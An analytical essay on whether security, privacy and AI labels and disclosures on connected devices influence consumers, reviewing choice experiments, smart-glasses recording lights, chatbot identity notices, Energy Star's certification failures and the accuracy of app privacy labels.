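The simplest way to value a label is to ask people what they would do. In *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior*, Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues interviewed 24 people about smart devices they had bought. Most had not considered privacy or security before buying, and became concerned only after media reports, friends' comments or odd behaviour by the device. Yet participants said they would pay 10% to 30% of a device's price to have privacy and security information before buying, though they did not have to spend the money when they answered.

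In a choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between products whose features and prices vary, and researchers infer from these choices how much participants value each feature. The result is often expressed as willingness to pay, the most a buyer would pay for a product or one of its features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label has a coefficient of 0.6 and each dollar of price has a coefficient of -0.02. Every product then gets a score:

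score = 0.6 (if it has the label) − 0.02 × price in dollars

In the standard model, the chance of choosing a product is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score. If two cameras are identical except for the label, which adds 0.6 to the score, shoppers choose the labelled one 1.82 times as often (*e* to the power of 0.6), giving it about 65% of sales. Each extra dollar on its price lowers its score by 0.02, so shoppers split evenly again when it costs $30 more (0.6 ÷ 0.02). That $30 is their willingness to pay for the label.

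People may care less about price when they aren't spending real money, which can distort the estimate. If that halved the price coefficient to -0.01, the same division would give $60, double the original estimate, even though people liked the label no more than before.

Researchers can reduce this problem by putting money at stake, with rules that make an honest answer the most profitable one. Economists call such a design incentive-compatible.

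### Seven labels in Britain

The largest of these experiments compared label designs. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, recruited 3,000 UK adults online and analysed the answers of the 2,918 who passed the attention checks. The products were security cameras, smart televisions, thermostats and wearables. Each product had standard or premium features, a label or no label, and one of five prices, from the market average to 40% above it. Participants made ten choices for each of two device types, each time picking one of three products or none.

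Each participant was randomly assigned one of seven labels. Three were grades on a green-to-red scale from A to G, modelled on energy labels. One was a seal of approval borrowed from Secured by Design, an existing scheme for physical security. The other three were information labels, which stated whether the device connected to the internet, how long it would get security updates and whether it shared personal information with third parties.

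The table shows the odds of choosing a device with each label, relative to the same device without one, averaged across the four device types. A figure of 1 means the label made no difference.

| Label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Information: long support, no sharing, plus a security icon | 5.46 |
| Information: long support, no sharing | 5.21 |
| Grade A | 3.56 |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 |
| Grade D | 2.22 |
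| Information: short support, data shared with third parties | 2.09 |
| Grade G | 0.84 |

Premium features had a larger effect than any label, with an average odds ratio of 11.8. But people still seemed willing to pay considerably more for products with the best label: about £42 extra on a £100 camera, £49 on a £160 thermostat, £25 on a £70 wearable and £91 on a £351 television. The camera figure was nearly as high as the £48 they would pay for better features. Age, gender and existing security habits made no consistent difference.

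The seal did almost as well as an A, so the FCC's choice of a single pass-or-fail mark rather than several grades does not look like a serious mistake. But when participants saw all three kinds of label, only 12.6% thought the seal would be the most helpful for buying a secure product, compared with 46.5% for the information label and 40.8% for the grades. The seal's design may have counted against it. Of the 72 people who commented on it, 28% found it slightly outdated, and 7% wanted it to mention "digital" or "cyber" so that nobody would think it referred to physical security.

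The middle grade also made products more appealing than no label did, which weakens the worry that a mediocre score would be worse for a maker than leaving the product unlabelled. Only G reduced a product's appeal, and that effect was clearly significant only for cameras. Singapore's one-star label could raise or lower appeal, since it is the lowest grade, like G, but still a pass.

The most troubling result is in the sixth row of the table. The odds of participants choosing a device were about twice as high when it had a label disclosing short support and data sharing as when the same device had no label. Participants may have taken the presence of a label as a sign of openness or official scrutiny, regardless of its content. If shoppers react the same way, a maker could increase sales by disclosing bad practices on a tidy label.

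On average, participants thought that even a device labelled A had a 43% chance of being vulnerable to hacking, compared with 63% for one labelled G.

### What an update guarantee is worth

In *Security Update Labels* (2019), Morgner, Mai and colleagues tested a narrower label that gives the date until which the maker guarantees security updates and how quickly it will fix a reported flaw. They proposed making the label compulsory, so that a maker offering no guarantee would have to say so.

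They recruited 1,620 German crowdworkers in December 2018 and kept 1,466 after excluding careless or suspicious responses. About half chose between smart home cameras, which people in an earlier test had considered a high security risk, and the rest between smart weather stations, which seemed less risky. Each product had seven attributes, which for the camera were price, resolution, field of view, frame rate, zoom and the two update entries. Participants made ten choices, each between four products or none.

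The update period mattered most for both cameras and weather stations. It accounted for 31% of the overall influence on camera choices, about twice the 15% for price, while the speed of fixes accounted for 14%. For weather stations, the update period accounted for 20% and price for 17%.

The model also gives points to each level of an attribute, which shows how much particular improvements were worth:

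| Change to the camera | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Price falls from €160 to €100 | 81 |
| Guaranteed updates rise from none to two years | 126 |
| Guaranteed updates rise from two years to six | 83 |

The average participant valued four extra years of updates about as much as a €60 discount, and valued having any guarantee at all even more.

Two of the ten choices were a more direct test of this. Everyone saw the same four cameras twice, but one camera had no guarantee in one version and promised six years of updates, and fixes within ten days, in the other. With the guarantee, its share of choices rose from 6.6% to 53.4%. The same change raised a weather station's share from 9.5% to 32.7%.

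A shift that large would transform the camera market, but there are good reasons to doubt it would happen in a shop. The researchers explained every attribute and quizzed participants on what each meant. Prices ranged only from €100 to €160, although some cameras on the market cost €50. An attribute's share of influence depends on the range tested, so a wider price range would have made price look more important.

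Some answers are also unlikely to reflect how people really shop. In one group of 221 weather station participants, the two update entries accounted for 60% of the influence on their choices and price for only 6%, but few people buying a €100 gadget can care so little about its price.

Morgner and colleagues mention a German government test with a more modest result. In 2017, a representative sample shopped in simulated online stores where electronic products carried a label showing their expected lifespan, from 0 to 20 years. Participants noticed the label, but price and brand influenced them more. Neither Morgner and colleagues nor Johnson and colleagues included brand, one of the main things real shoppers use to judge whether a device is safe.

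### A speaker that nobody could buy

The American experiment resembled a real purchase more closely. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues recruited 180 US participants in 2021 for what looked like market research with a major retailer. Participants expected to win a discount coupon for a new smart speaker or smoke detector with a list price of $60.

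The researchers used a multiple price list, a table of paired offers. In every row, one offer was a $35 coupon for, say, a speaker that would get no security updates. The other was a coupon for the same speaker with automatic updates, and its value fell row by row from $35 to $10. Someone who chose the speaker with updates at $20 but not at $15 was willing to give up between $15 and $20 for the updates. The researchers said they would pick one row at random and honour the participant's choice in it, so a careless answer could lead to a worse coupon.

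In the first phase, 130 people valued single improvements. Most of the protections that replaced a clearly bad practice were worth around $12 or $13 in the statistical model, or about a fifth of the device's price. The second phase showed 50 other people complete labels with five entries for a smart speaker. They would pay:

- about $38 more for the speaker with the most protective label than for the one with the least protective
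- about $34 more for the speaker with the most protective label than for one with no information
- about $23 *less* for the speaker with the least protective label than for one with no information.

Participants valued a label full of good practices at more than half the price of the speaker, but at less than the combined value of the five improvements taken separately. They sometimes put convenience ahead of protection. For instance, they recognised that two-step login was safer than a password alone, but would not pay more for it.

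The last result in the list appears to contradict the British finding that a label with bad information is better than no label. But the American label was worse than Johnson and colleagues', which listed data sharing and a short support period, because it also showed that the speaker had no access control and no security updates. The American participants had also correctly answered questions about what every entry meant. Plausibly, shoppers give some credit for disclosure itself and withdraw it once they understand that the contents are alarming.

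Fifteen of the 50 participants said that without a label, they would assume the speaker was much like others on the market. The makers of the worst products therefore have a good reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, which is why Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommended compulsory labels.

The choices in this study differed from real purchases. The speaker did not exist, and after the survey the researchers explained the deception and paid everyone a $10 bonus. Even participants who believed the story were trading the value of a coupon, which may feel less painful than spending their own cash. Anyone who did not really want the device had little reason to care which coupon they got.

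The participants were also unusually interested and well informed. Of the 737 people who finished the first phase's screening questions, only 159 completed the main survey. More than half of those asked to define "identifiable" cloud storage got it wrong, often thinking it meant that only they could log in to see their data. People who defined the terms correctly were willing to pay about $4 more. The second phase dropped everyone who misunderstood an entry, so its figures describe shoppers who understood the whole label.

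Stated intentions seem more reliable for ranking label entries than for estimating what people would pay for them. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues had earlier surveyed 1,371 people about how individual entries would affect their willingness to buy (*Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*). The answers resembled those in the coupon study, where people would nearly always pay for the improvements that made them keener to buy.

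### Real money, small stakes

A more recent experiment used actual payments, but tested an AI shopping service instead of a device. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) let 610 people recruited online choose between a standard basket of products and one personalised by AI. Personalisation earned them more money immediately, but their data might then leak to a pricing algorithm, which would offer them a worse deal in the next stage.

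Participants later bid for a privacy label covering a second round with a new service. They stated the most they would pay, and would buy the label at a randomly drawn price if that price was no higher than their bid. The best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them, since a higher bid risked paying too much and a lower one risked missing a good deal. On average, participants bid more than the financial harm from a leak would justify.

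That result contrasts with field experiments, mentioned by Erlei and colleagues, in which many consumers refused to pay even modest premiums for more privacy. This experiment's design may explain part of the difference. People bargained over 100 coins, worth $2 in total, so overbidding cost them cents. The label also guaranteed that no leak would affect them in the second round, so they were bidding for protection as well as information, and a label on a real device can't guarantee that protection.

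### What would the word "AI" do?

None of the three device experiments put the word "AI" on a label. Their results do not easily apply to AI labels, because buyers disagree on whether AI in a speaker is a feature or a risk, while almost everyone thinks six years of updates are better than two.

The closest thing to an AI label in the coupon study was a line about personalisation, which often relies on AI. Emami-Naeini and colleagues expected people to pay more for a device that did not use their data for personalisation. A few participants did worry about how much data it would need, but many wanted it and would pay extra for it, so a line meant as a privacy disclosure worked partly as an advertisement.

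Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose the price coefficient is again the invented -0.02, and "contains AI" has a coefficient of 0.6 for half of buyers and -0.6 for the other half. Half the buyers would then pay $30 more for the product with AI and half would want a $30 discount, but the average coefficient would be zero, the same as if nobody cared. A study of the word "AI" would therefore have to report how reactions vary between people and between products, since the same buyer might welcome AI in a vacuum cleaner and avoid it in a toy.

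Vagueness may matter as much as the word itself. Erlei and colleagues told some participants that the chance of a costly event was exactly 30%, and others only that it was between 10% and 50%. In each group, some people faced a data leak and the rest faced a random surcharge of the same size. About half of those given the exact figure chose the AI service, whether they faced a leak or a surcharge. Among those given the range, significantly fewer chose it when they faced a leak than when they faced a surcharge.

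A label that reads only "uses AI" leaves shoppers to guess what the model does and where the data goes. If the experiment is a good guide, some people would avoid the product because of that uncertainty, including some who would have accepted the facts had they known them. A more specific label could therefore help honest makers as well as buyers, though the experiment varied the odds of a leak, not the wording of labels.

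### From the screen to the shop

In all three device experiments, the label appeared in plain view beside the price. In a shop, it would compete for attention with brands, reviews, special offers and the other logos on the box. The support period would be even easier to miss under the FCC's design, because shoppers would have to scan a QR code to see it. If one shopper in five scanned the code, and the information raised a product's share from 50% to 65% among those shoppers only, its overall share would rise to 53%.

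People are also poor judges of which label they will use. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four designs for light bulbs, cameras and thermostats with 500 participants. Participants first expected the labels with the most information to help them most, but after using the labels to compare products, they moved towards designs that took less effort. This is consistent with the British results, because Johnson and colleagues' successful information label contained only three main facts.

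### Sales at a Dutch online shop

Large Dutch online shops already have to show support periods, so their sales provide some evidence on what people buy. In *IoT Market Dynamics*, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) obtained a leading Dutch online retailer's monthly sales figures for January 2019 to August 2023. The figures covered 385 cameras, printers, speakers and watches that the Consumentenbond, the main Dutch consumer association, had tested.

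Devices whose product pages on the retailer's site gave complete information about updates had 69% higher sales, after the researchers allowed for price, test ratings, customer ratings and the number of reviews. Sales were also 56% higher for each 1.5-point increase in a device's security and privacy rating, on a scale from 1 to 10. The association between this rating and sales weakened as the price rose.

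The 69% is consistent with labels increasing sales, but it is weak evidence that they do. It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. The researchers collected the product pages in mid-2023, so they could not tell whether the update information was there when people bought the devices in earlier years. Shops may also fill in the details more carefully for products that already sell well. Vetrivel and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim.

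The 56% is even less likely to reflect what shoppers read. The ratings came from a membership organisation that about 5% of Dutch households belong to, and they were not correlated with customers' star ratings. Without the statistical adjustments, devices with better security ratings did not sell noticeably more. The adjustment for the number of reviews a device has at the shop is also questionable. That number closely follows the device's sales, so controlling for it partly removes the differences in sales that the model is meant to explain.

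Smart speakers are a counterexample. Four models accounted for about 56% of the speakers sold, even though they cost more than average and had below-average security and privacy ratings. Their buyers were probably paying for sound quality, a familiar brand or a voice assistant that worked with their other devices.

An online shop could find out much more by showing a label to a randomly chosen half of its visitors and comparing what the two groups buy. Labelled products have been on sale in Singapore for years, so researchers could run such a test there now. In the United States, they will have to wait until a product carries the Cyber Trust Mark. Comparing sales of labelled and unlabelled products would probably overstate the mark's effect, because the first makers to apply are likely to include well-known brands whose products would have sold well anyway.

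## Do disclosures change how people use a device?

A shopper may look at a label once, but other disclosures reach people who live with a device or walk past it, such as a light that comes on when a camera records or a spoken notice that a voice belongs to an AI. These disclosures change behavior only if people notice them, understand them, believe they matter and act on them. If 60% of the people who reached each of these four steps completed it, only about 13% would complete them all.

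### The light beside the webcam

A webcam light is about as simple as a notice can be, and it sits just above the screen the user is looking at. In *Somebody’s Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues measured how often people notice it. They invited 98 people to a laboratory, supposedly for a study of how people perform computer tasks. Participants read a passage, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk, and at a random moment the laptop's camera recorded them for ten seconds with its blue light on. The camera recorded them again while they took a test on paper in front of the laptop.

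Only 28% of participants mentioned the light or the camera when asked whether anything unexpected had happened during the computer task. More recognised the light in a list of possible events, and the recordings support the higher figure, since 49% looked at the camera. The researchers then tested 81 new people. About half of them also got a stronger signal, a see-through red camera symbol that flashed across the whole screen and then blinked in a corner.

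| Share who picked the signal from a list | During the computer task | During the paper task |
|---|---|---|
| Light, first experiment | 45% | 5% |
| Light, second experiment | 41% | 5% |
| Light and flashing red symbol, second experiment | 93% | 59% |

The symbol largely solved the problem of people not noticing the indicator, at least when they were at the computer, but it did not measurably improve their understanding. Only 25% of the people shown the symbol reported that the camera had started recording, compared with 38% of those shown the light alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Some remembered red arrows or shapes. In the first experiment too, 20 of the 44 people who picked the light did not pick the recording, though some may not have realised they could tick both.

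People who notice the light may still not believe it matters. Portnoff and colleagues also surveyed 492 webcam owners, of whom 19 had seen the light come on when they were not using the camera. Eighteen attributed it to normal behaviour or human error. The other, whose computer had caught a virus that demanded money, covered the camera with black tape. Many of the 18 were probably right, but if a light usually comes on for harmless reasons, people learn to explain it away.

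The experiment may understate how alert people are at home, where they have more to hide than in a laboratory. But the paper task, during which almost nobody noticed, is a fair model of much household technology, because people sit near a smart speaker or an indoor camera while doing something else.

### The light on the glasses

Bystanders have a harder task than laptop users, because they may not know there is a device to look at. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses look like ordinary eyewear but contain a camera, five microphones and an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer sees. A white light on the front flashes briefly for a photo and blinks throughout a video.

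Two German authorities examined this light and disagreed. The Federal Network Agency enforces a ban on everyday objects that disguise a recording device, which it used against the doll Cayla. It looked at several models from various distances and in different lighting, and concluded that a bystander could clearly recognise a recording from up to five metres away, so it saw no grounds to ban them. The agency would not show Nicolaus its inspection records (*Debatte um Smart Glasses*, 2026).

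Hamburg's data protection authority took apart the first-generation model and published its findings on 10 September 2026. It found that the light was essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight and useful only to people standing close and looking straight at the frame, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026).

The two authorities were partly answering different legal questions. The first had to decide whether the glasses are a hidden camera, and the second whether people learn enough about what happens to their data. A clearly visible light could pass the first test and fail the second, since it doesn't show who will receive the pictures. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) quotes the Hamburg authority as saying that wearers would have to add something, such as a pictogram or a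 spoken warning.

They also disagree about how easy the light is to see. Counting how many unsuspecting passers-by notice it would be a better test than an inspection by officials who know where to look. Ireland's regulator has said that nobody has demonstrated comprehensive field testing of the light, while Meta says it tested brightness and blinking extensively, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta addresses privacy concerns regarding AI Glasses*. Academic evidence has a similar gap. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey, notes that one study of everyday use relied on wearers' experiences and bystanders' accounts without measuring how often bystanders detect recording.

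The webcam experiment is only a rough guide. People look at each other's faces more than at the top of a laptop, which should make an indicator there easier to notice, but they look only for seconds, often in daylight and from an angle.

Even bystanders who notice the light may not understand it. In *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about such glasses, users reported that many bystanders did not know what the light was for, because it was not the blinking red light that people associate with recording. One user, who liked "how sneaky they are," said that a fiancée who objected to phone pictures did not notice the glasses taking them.

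Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China, after explaining to everyone where the light was and what it meant. Only 41% of bystanders rated the light sufficient, and wearers rated it no better, at 35%, even though they have the least reason to complain. Just 6% of bystanders and 18% of wearers thought the light alone was enough. Around four in ten bystanders gave each of four reasons: the light is too small, it disappears in bright surroundings, it means nothing to people who don't know the product, and wearers can cover it. The sample was highly educated, and the survey measured opinions about the light, not whether people see it.

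### When the AI looks and the light stays off

A recording light shows when a device is recording, but not necessarily when its AI is in use. The Hamburg investigators found that when a wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings without taking a photo or video, the light glows dimly on the first-generation glasses and stays off on the second. The assistant may need a picture to answer, so the AI in the second-generation glasses can analyze a stranger without any signal. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, also warns in *Smart glasses* that the light doesn't always show every function in use.

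Meta has concentrated on stopping people from covering or tampering with the light. Its second-generation glasses disable the camera if something blocks the light, and an update in summer 2026 also disables it if someone has damaged or removed the light. On 27 August the company announced another fix, which stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reported that this fix works.

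These fixes protect bystanders from dishonest wearers, but they don't make an uncovered light easier to see or make it turn on when the wearer asks the assistant a question. Meta has also run advertisements explaining what the light means. TNW's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED* objects that this relies on bystanders learning a signal, when European law puts the obligation on the person recording.

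### Who has to tell the stranger?

EU data protection law exempts purely personal activities, so someone who films a friend and shows the video only to family has no duty under it to inform passers-by. A similar gap lets householders run face recognition on their doorbells without notifying visitors. France's regulator still asks people wearing smart glasses to tell those nearby, and to switch the glasses off wherever they would have to switch off a phone (CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026)).

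The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* on 13 October 2026. The statement says that the exemption does not cover a company that decides how and why to process the data, for example when its AI analyses a camera image with other people in it. Such a company must inform those people itself and should not rely on the wearer to do so. The board's chair suggested bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs that are "hard to ignore".

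Manufacturers should bear the duty to alert bystanders, because a company can build a signal into every pair of smart glasses, while wearers may forget or prefer not to give one. But the EDPB's statement is preliminary and does not bind any particular company (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*). Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have since asked for a coordinated EU position. The European Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged the need for safeguards but said she was confident in the existing rules (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). Member states also support changes to data protection law that could make it easier to train AI on such footage, partly by removing people's unconditional right to object. Under those changes, a bystander who saw and understood a notice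 would be less able to act on it.

### Notices that come to the bystander

If people miss a device's light, the device could alert them in another way. In the Chinese survey, 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers favoured a sound. More bystanders than wearers favoured phone notifications (41% against 25%), while more wearers than bystanders favoured having the wearer tell people (60% against 35%). A spoken warning from the wearer is the easiest to understand, but it depends on the wearer's goodwill, and wearers in the survey were less willing to ask for consent in advance than bystanders wanted them to be.

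Jakkamsetti and colleagues built Wi-Fi announcements that would put the notice on the bystander's phone. Each message lists the device's sensors and includes a check that nobody has tampered with the device's software, so a hijacked motion detector could not keep broadcasting a notice that it is harmless. In the researchers' example, a hotel guest with epilepsy learns from the notice that the smoke alarm has a strobe light and can ask for another setting.

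However, Wi-Fi announcements can travel up to 100 metres, far enough in a block of flats to reach dozens of neighbours who will never come near the camera. Unless phones filtered them heavily, people would switch the messages off. The prototype's designers also left open what people would do with the information.

Wang and colleagues asked bystanders how they would respond to a wearable camera in six imagined scenes. Between 52% and 80% said they would avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop. In most scenes only 10% to 15% would put up with it, but 35% would in a professional setting, where objecting may be awkward. These are stated intentions, and people are probably bolder in a questionnaire than in person. Avoiding the camera is also a poor remedy if it belongs to an employer or a landlord.

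Other systems try to protect bystanders without asking them to do anything. One system covered in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* tries to hide everyone except the person the wearer is dealing with. In a test with 16 people, it protected 98% of bystanders and kept 96% of the intended subjects visible, though fast movement caused errors. A less convenient design has bystanders carry a light that flashes to signal whether the glasses should blur their faces. The glasses detected the flashes 85% of the time in controlled tests. For people who don't want to appear in a stranger's video, automatic blurring seems more promising than any notice, but it won't reassure them because they can't tell it is happening.

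### Codes that people have to scan

People must scan a QR code before they can read the disclosure, and American food labels show how this can fail. A 2016 law allowed companies to disclose bioengineered (genetically modified) ingredients through a code instead of words on the package, but required the US Department of Agriculture to first study whether shoppers could use one. In that study, published in 2017, about 85% of participants ran into technical problems. Many took the code for marketing and did not realise it led to information about the food.

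The department accepted that codes alone did not give shoppers enough access and added the option of a number they could text. In 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that this did not satisfy the law. Companies could choose either the number or the code, so a package with only a code was as hard to use as before.

Scanning has become much easier since 2017, when many phones still needed a separate app, and buyers of connected devices often need a phone to set them up anyway. Technical failures would therefore be rarer today. People may well still not know what the code is for, because a code on a doorbell's box could lead to a manual, an app or an advertisement. Printing "Security updates until June 2028: scan for details" next to the code would explain its purpose and give the date even to people who never scan it.

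### Being told that the voice is an AI

Spoken notices are harder to miss than lights or codes, and they can change behaviour a great deal. Luo and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, who received sales calls from either human workers or a chatbot. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as proficient workers. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%.

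The notice got through all four steps, but that doesn't prove it led to better decisions. Customers who heard it turned down an offer that others accepted from an equally effective machine that gave no notice. Some may have had good reasons, such as not wanting to discuss money with a computer, and others may have been prejudiced against it. The notice gave them the choice, which is a benefit whatever they decided, but a company would rather not give notice because customers may then refuse.

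The 80% figure should not be applied to household devices. These customers answered the phone expecting a person, whereas the owner of a smart speaker already knows that it is a machine. People have also used much better chatbots in the years since 2019, which could weaken the reaction, or the reaction could be stronger if they have come to distrust automated sales calls. The closest household equivalent is a courier who hears a voice from a doorbell. The courier might well speak differently after learning that no one is home and that a model is composing the replies.

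### Do reminders reduce attachment?

Some laws require companion chatbots to remind users every hour or every few hours that they are talking to software, on the assumption that people forget this if they talk for long enough. This is plausible for young children, but an adult who has used a companion for months usually knows that it is software and is attached to it anyway, so the reminder gives them no new information.

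Critics argued in 2025 and 2026 that reminders could harm lonely users. Someone who turns to a chatbot in distress, perhaps because no one else is available, may hear "I am not a person" as a rejection or as proof that they are alone. On this view, reminders do the most harm to the people they are meant to protect, and may interrupt them just as they start to talk about something painful.

There are reasonable arguments for reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot, even if they already know it and the reminder may upset them. Someone three hours into an intimate conversation may not have that fact in mind, and may benefit from recalling it before acting on the chatbot's advice. Distress during the conversation also has to be weighed against a dependence that might otherwise deepen over months. A company can also word the reminder kindly, or withhold it during a crisis and offer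 human help instead.

The argument against reminders is strongest for those that only repeat that the user is talking to an AI. But a suggestion to take a break, as in Oregon's bill, addresses overuse directly. Someone absorbed in a conversation may not know that three hours have passed. Chatbot companies could test both kinds by randomly assigning users to receive no reminder, an identity reminder or a break reminder, then comparing their hours of use, loneliness and contact with other people over several months. Measuring only whether users close the app would miss the harm that critics fear.

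### Does a security mark make owners less careful?

A notice can also fail by reassuring people too much. The padlock in web browsers, for example, means that the connection to a website is encrypted, but people who notice it often assume that the website itself is safe, according to research cited by Portnoff and colleagues. They also don't change their behaviour when the padlock is missing.

The US Cyber Trust Mark could lead people to make the same mistake, because its name suggests general trustworthiness while its requirements cover only security. An owner might take the mark to mean that a camera's maker doesn't look at the recordings, and so never open the privacy settings. Another might keep a weak password because the camera is "certified". Researchers could test for these effects in Singapore, where some cameras are already labelled, by asking owners of labelled and unlabelled models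 what they think the label covers and checking how many have turned on two-step login. They would need to account for careful people being more likely to buy labelled products.

The webcam study offers slight evidence that taking precautions makes people less watchful. Among participants whose own webcam had once come on unexpectedly, 21% noticed the signal during the computer task, compared with 57% of the others. The researchers suggest that the first group had come to rely on precautions such as covering the lens. That explanation is weak, because only 7 of the 24 people in that group said they covered it, and with so few people the gap may have another cause.

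Signals that are accurate but incomplete pose a clearer risk. The better Meta teaches the public that its light means recording, the more confidently people will assume the camera is off when the light is off, even while the assistant is using it to examine the scene. Someone who had never heard of the light would remain unsure. Before publicising a signal, a maker should therefore extend it to every use of the sensor or state plainly which uses it leaves out.

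## Can a label be trusted, and does it stay true after the sale?

Even a clear, prominent label can be wrong. Some labels are false from the start because the maker lied or misunderstood its own product. Others become false when a software update changes the product after the sale.

### The gas-powered alarm clock

In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies. They gave each a website and a rented mailbox, and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 products that did not exist. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), the programme approved 15 and rejected two. The other three had received no answer when the investigation ended.

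Energy Star approved a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It also approved a "room air cleaner" that, judging by the picture on the fake company's website, was a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached (Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010)). Among the more believable products, it approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and didn't question a heat pump that was supposedly more efficient than any on its list. Real companies then asked to buy products from two of the fake firms.

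Energy Star relied mostly on manufacturers' own claims, and only 4 of the 20 products needed independent verification. In two of those cases the check worked because Energy Star required verification by a firm it had chosen. In another, the investigators got around the check by certifying that their own product met an ozone safety standard.

GAO's investigators were trying to cheat, so their result of 15 out of 20 is not an estimate of how many real Energy Star labels were false. An established brand has more to lose from a false claim than a fake company with a rented mailbox. Officials also said that tests of products on sale and rivals' checks on each other's claims kept the labels accurate. GAO did not test those controls, but an earlier review by the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general had found no evidence that self-certification was effective.

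Honest companies can mislabel products too. During a government investigation, the appliance maker Haier concluded that a defective part might have made four freezer models use more energy than it had reported.

After the scandal, Energy Star began changing its standards and certification process (Wendt, *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*). Since 2011 it has required tests by a recognised laboratory and a review by an outside certification body.

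### The makers' case for self-declaration

In 2024, the FCC cited GAO's investigation as a reason not to let makers award themselves the Cyber Trust Mark, though its order mistakenly says that the investigators obtained "UL certification". UL Solutions, the testing company that raised the example, and the other testing firms that took its side stood to gain from compulsory testing. Their interest doesn't weaken the example, because GAO didn't share it.

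Manufacturers objected mainly to the delay and the cost. LG Electronics predicted a "testing bottleneck" that would put companies off joining. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, expected the process to be complex and costly, and warned that high fees would deter participation. These objections are serious because the programme is voluntary, so a maker that finds certification too expensive can sell the same camera without a mark.

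The Consumer Technology Association proposed a compromise in which a maker would send the FCC documents showing how it met the security criteria. If the FCC agreed, the two would sign a licence allowing the maker to put the mark on one product line, a division's products or everything it sold. This is stricter than pure self-declaration, but a reviewer who reads only documents can still approve a product that doesn't exist, since GAO's fake products also came with suitable paperwork.

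Others suggested lighter checks for less risky products. UL replied that no clear line separates low-risk from high-risk connected devices, and the FCC thought different routes would make a new programme too complicated. The FCC did let makers test products in their own laboratories if the laboratories meet the same accreditation standards as independent ones. It expects competition among laboratories to keep fees down.

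Laboratories cannot be accredited for the programme until the FCC adopts the security standards, so testing queues have not caused any of the mark's delay so far. The testing bottleneck LG predicted could still appear when many makers apply at once.

### How accurate are app privacy labels?

App stores provide better evidence of what happens when companies fill in their own labels. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to label their apps' data collection, and Google introduced a similar label in 2022. Both labels rely mainly on what the developer declares.

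The Mozilla Foundation's *See No Evil* (February 2023) compared the Google Play labels of 40 of the most popular Android apps with their privacy policies. It found discrepancies in nearly 80% of the apps and gave 16 of the 40 its lowest grade. Google objected that a privacy policy often covers all of a company's products, while a label covers only one app. The objection is fair, because a mismatch doesn't show which document is wrong or what the app sends.

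In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues compared the privacy labels of 1,687 iPhone apps with the traffic the apps sent. They put identifiable data on the test phones, opened each app without touching anything in it, and checked whether that data left the phone. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, since an app may collect much more once someone logs in and starts using it.

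In January 2021, weeks after Apple's labels appeared, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler checked about two dozen apps and found more than a dozen labels that were misleading or inaccurate. His sample was small and not random, so it shows only that false labels were easy to find.

The error rates differ because the methods differ, so they can't show whether labels improved over time. Koch and colleagues' 16% is the most reliable figure for outright false statements. It is also worrying, because app developers risk removal from the store for false statements, while the maker of a doorbell sold through dozens of shops faces no comparable gatekeeper.

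Much of the inaccuracy is probably accidental. For a 2022 study, Li and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in Apple's label. The developers misunderstood its terms and often did not know what data other companies' code in their apps collected. A toymaker that rents its language model from another firm is in much the same position. Penalties alone won't correct mistakes that a maker doesn't know about, but a test might reveal them.

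### Products with less AI than advertised

Makers may be tempted to leave things out of security and privacy labels. With AI, they also have a reason to exaggerate, because many buyers see it as a feature. US regulators have brought several cases over exaggerated AI claims, often called "AI washing".

The case closest to household devices involved IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in home security systems. The company advertised that its software had been trained on millions of faces and had no gender or racial bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the training images came from only about 100,000 people, and that IntelliVision lacked the evidence to support its claims about bias. The settlement bars the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy.

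A week earlier, the FTC had announced a settlement with Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

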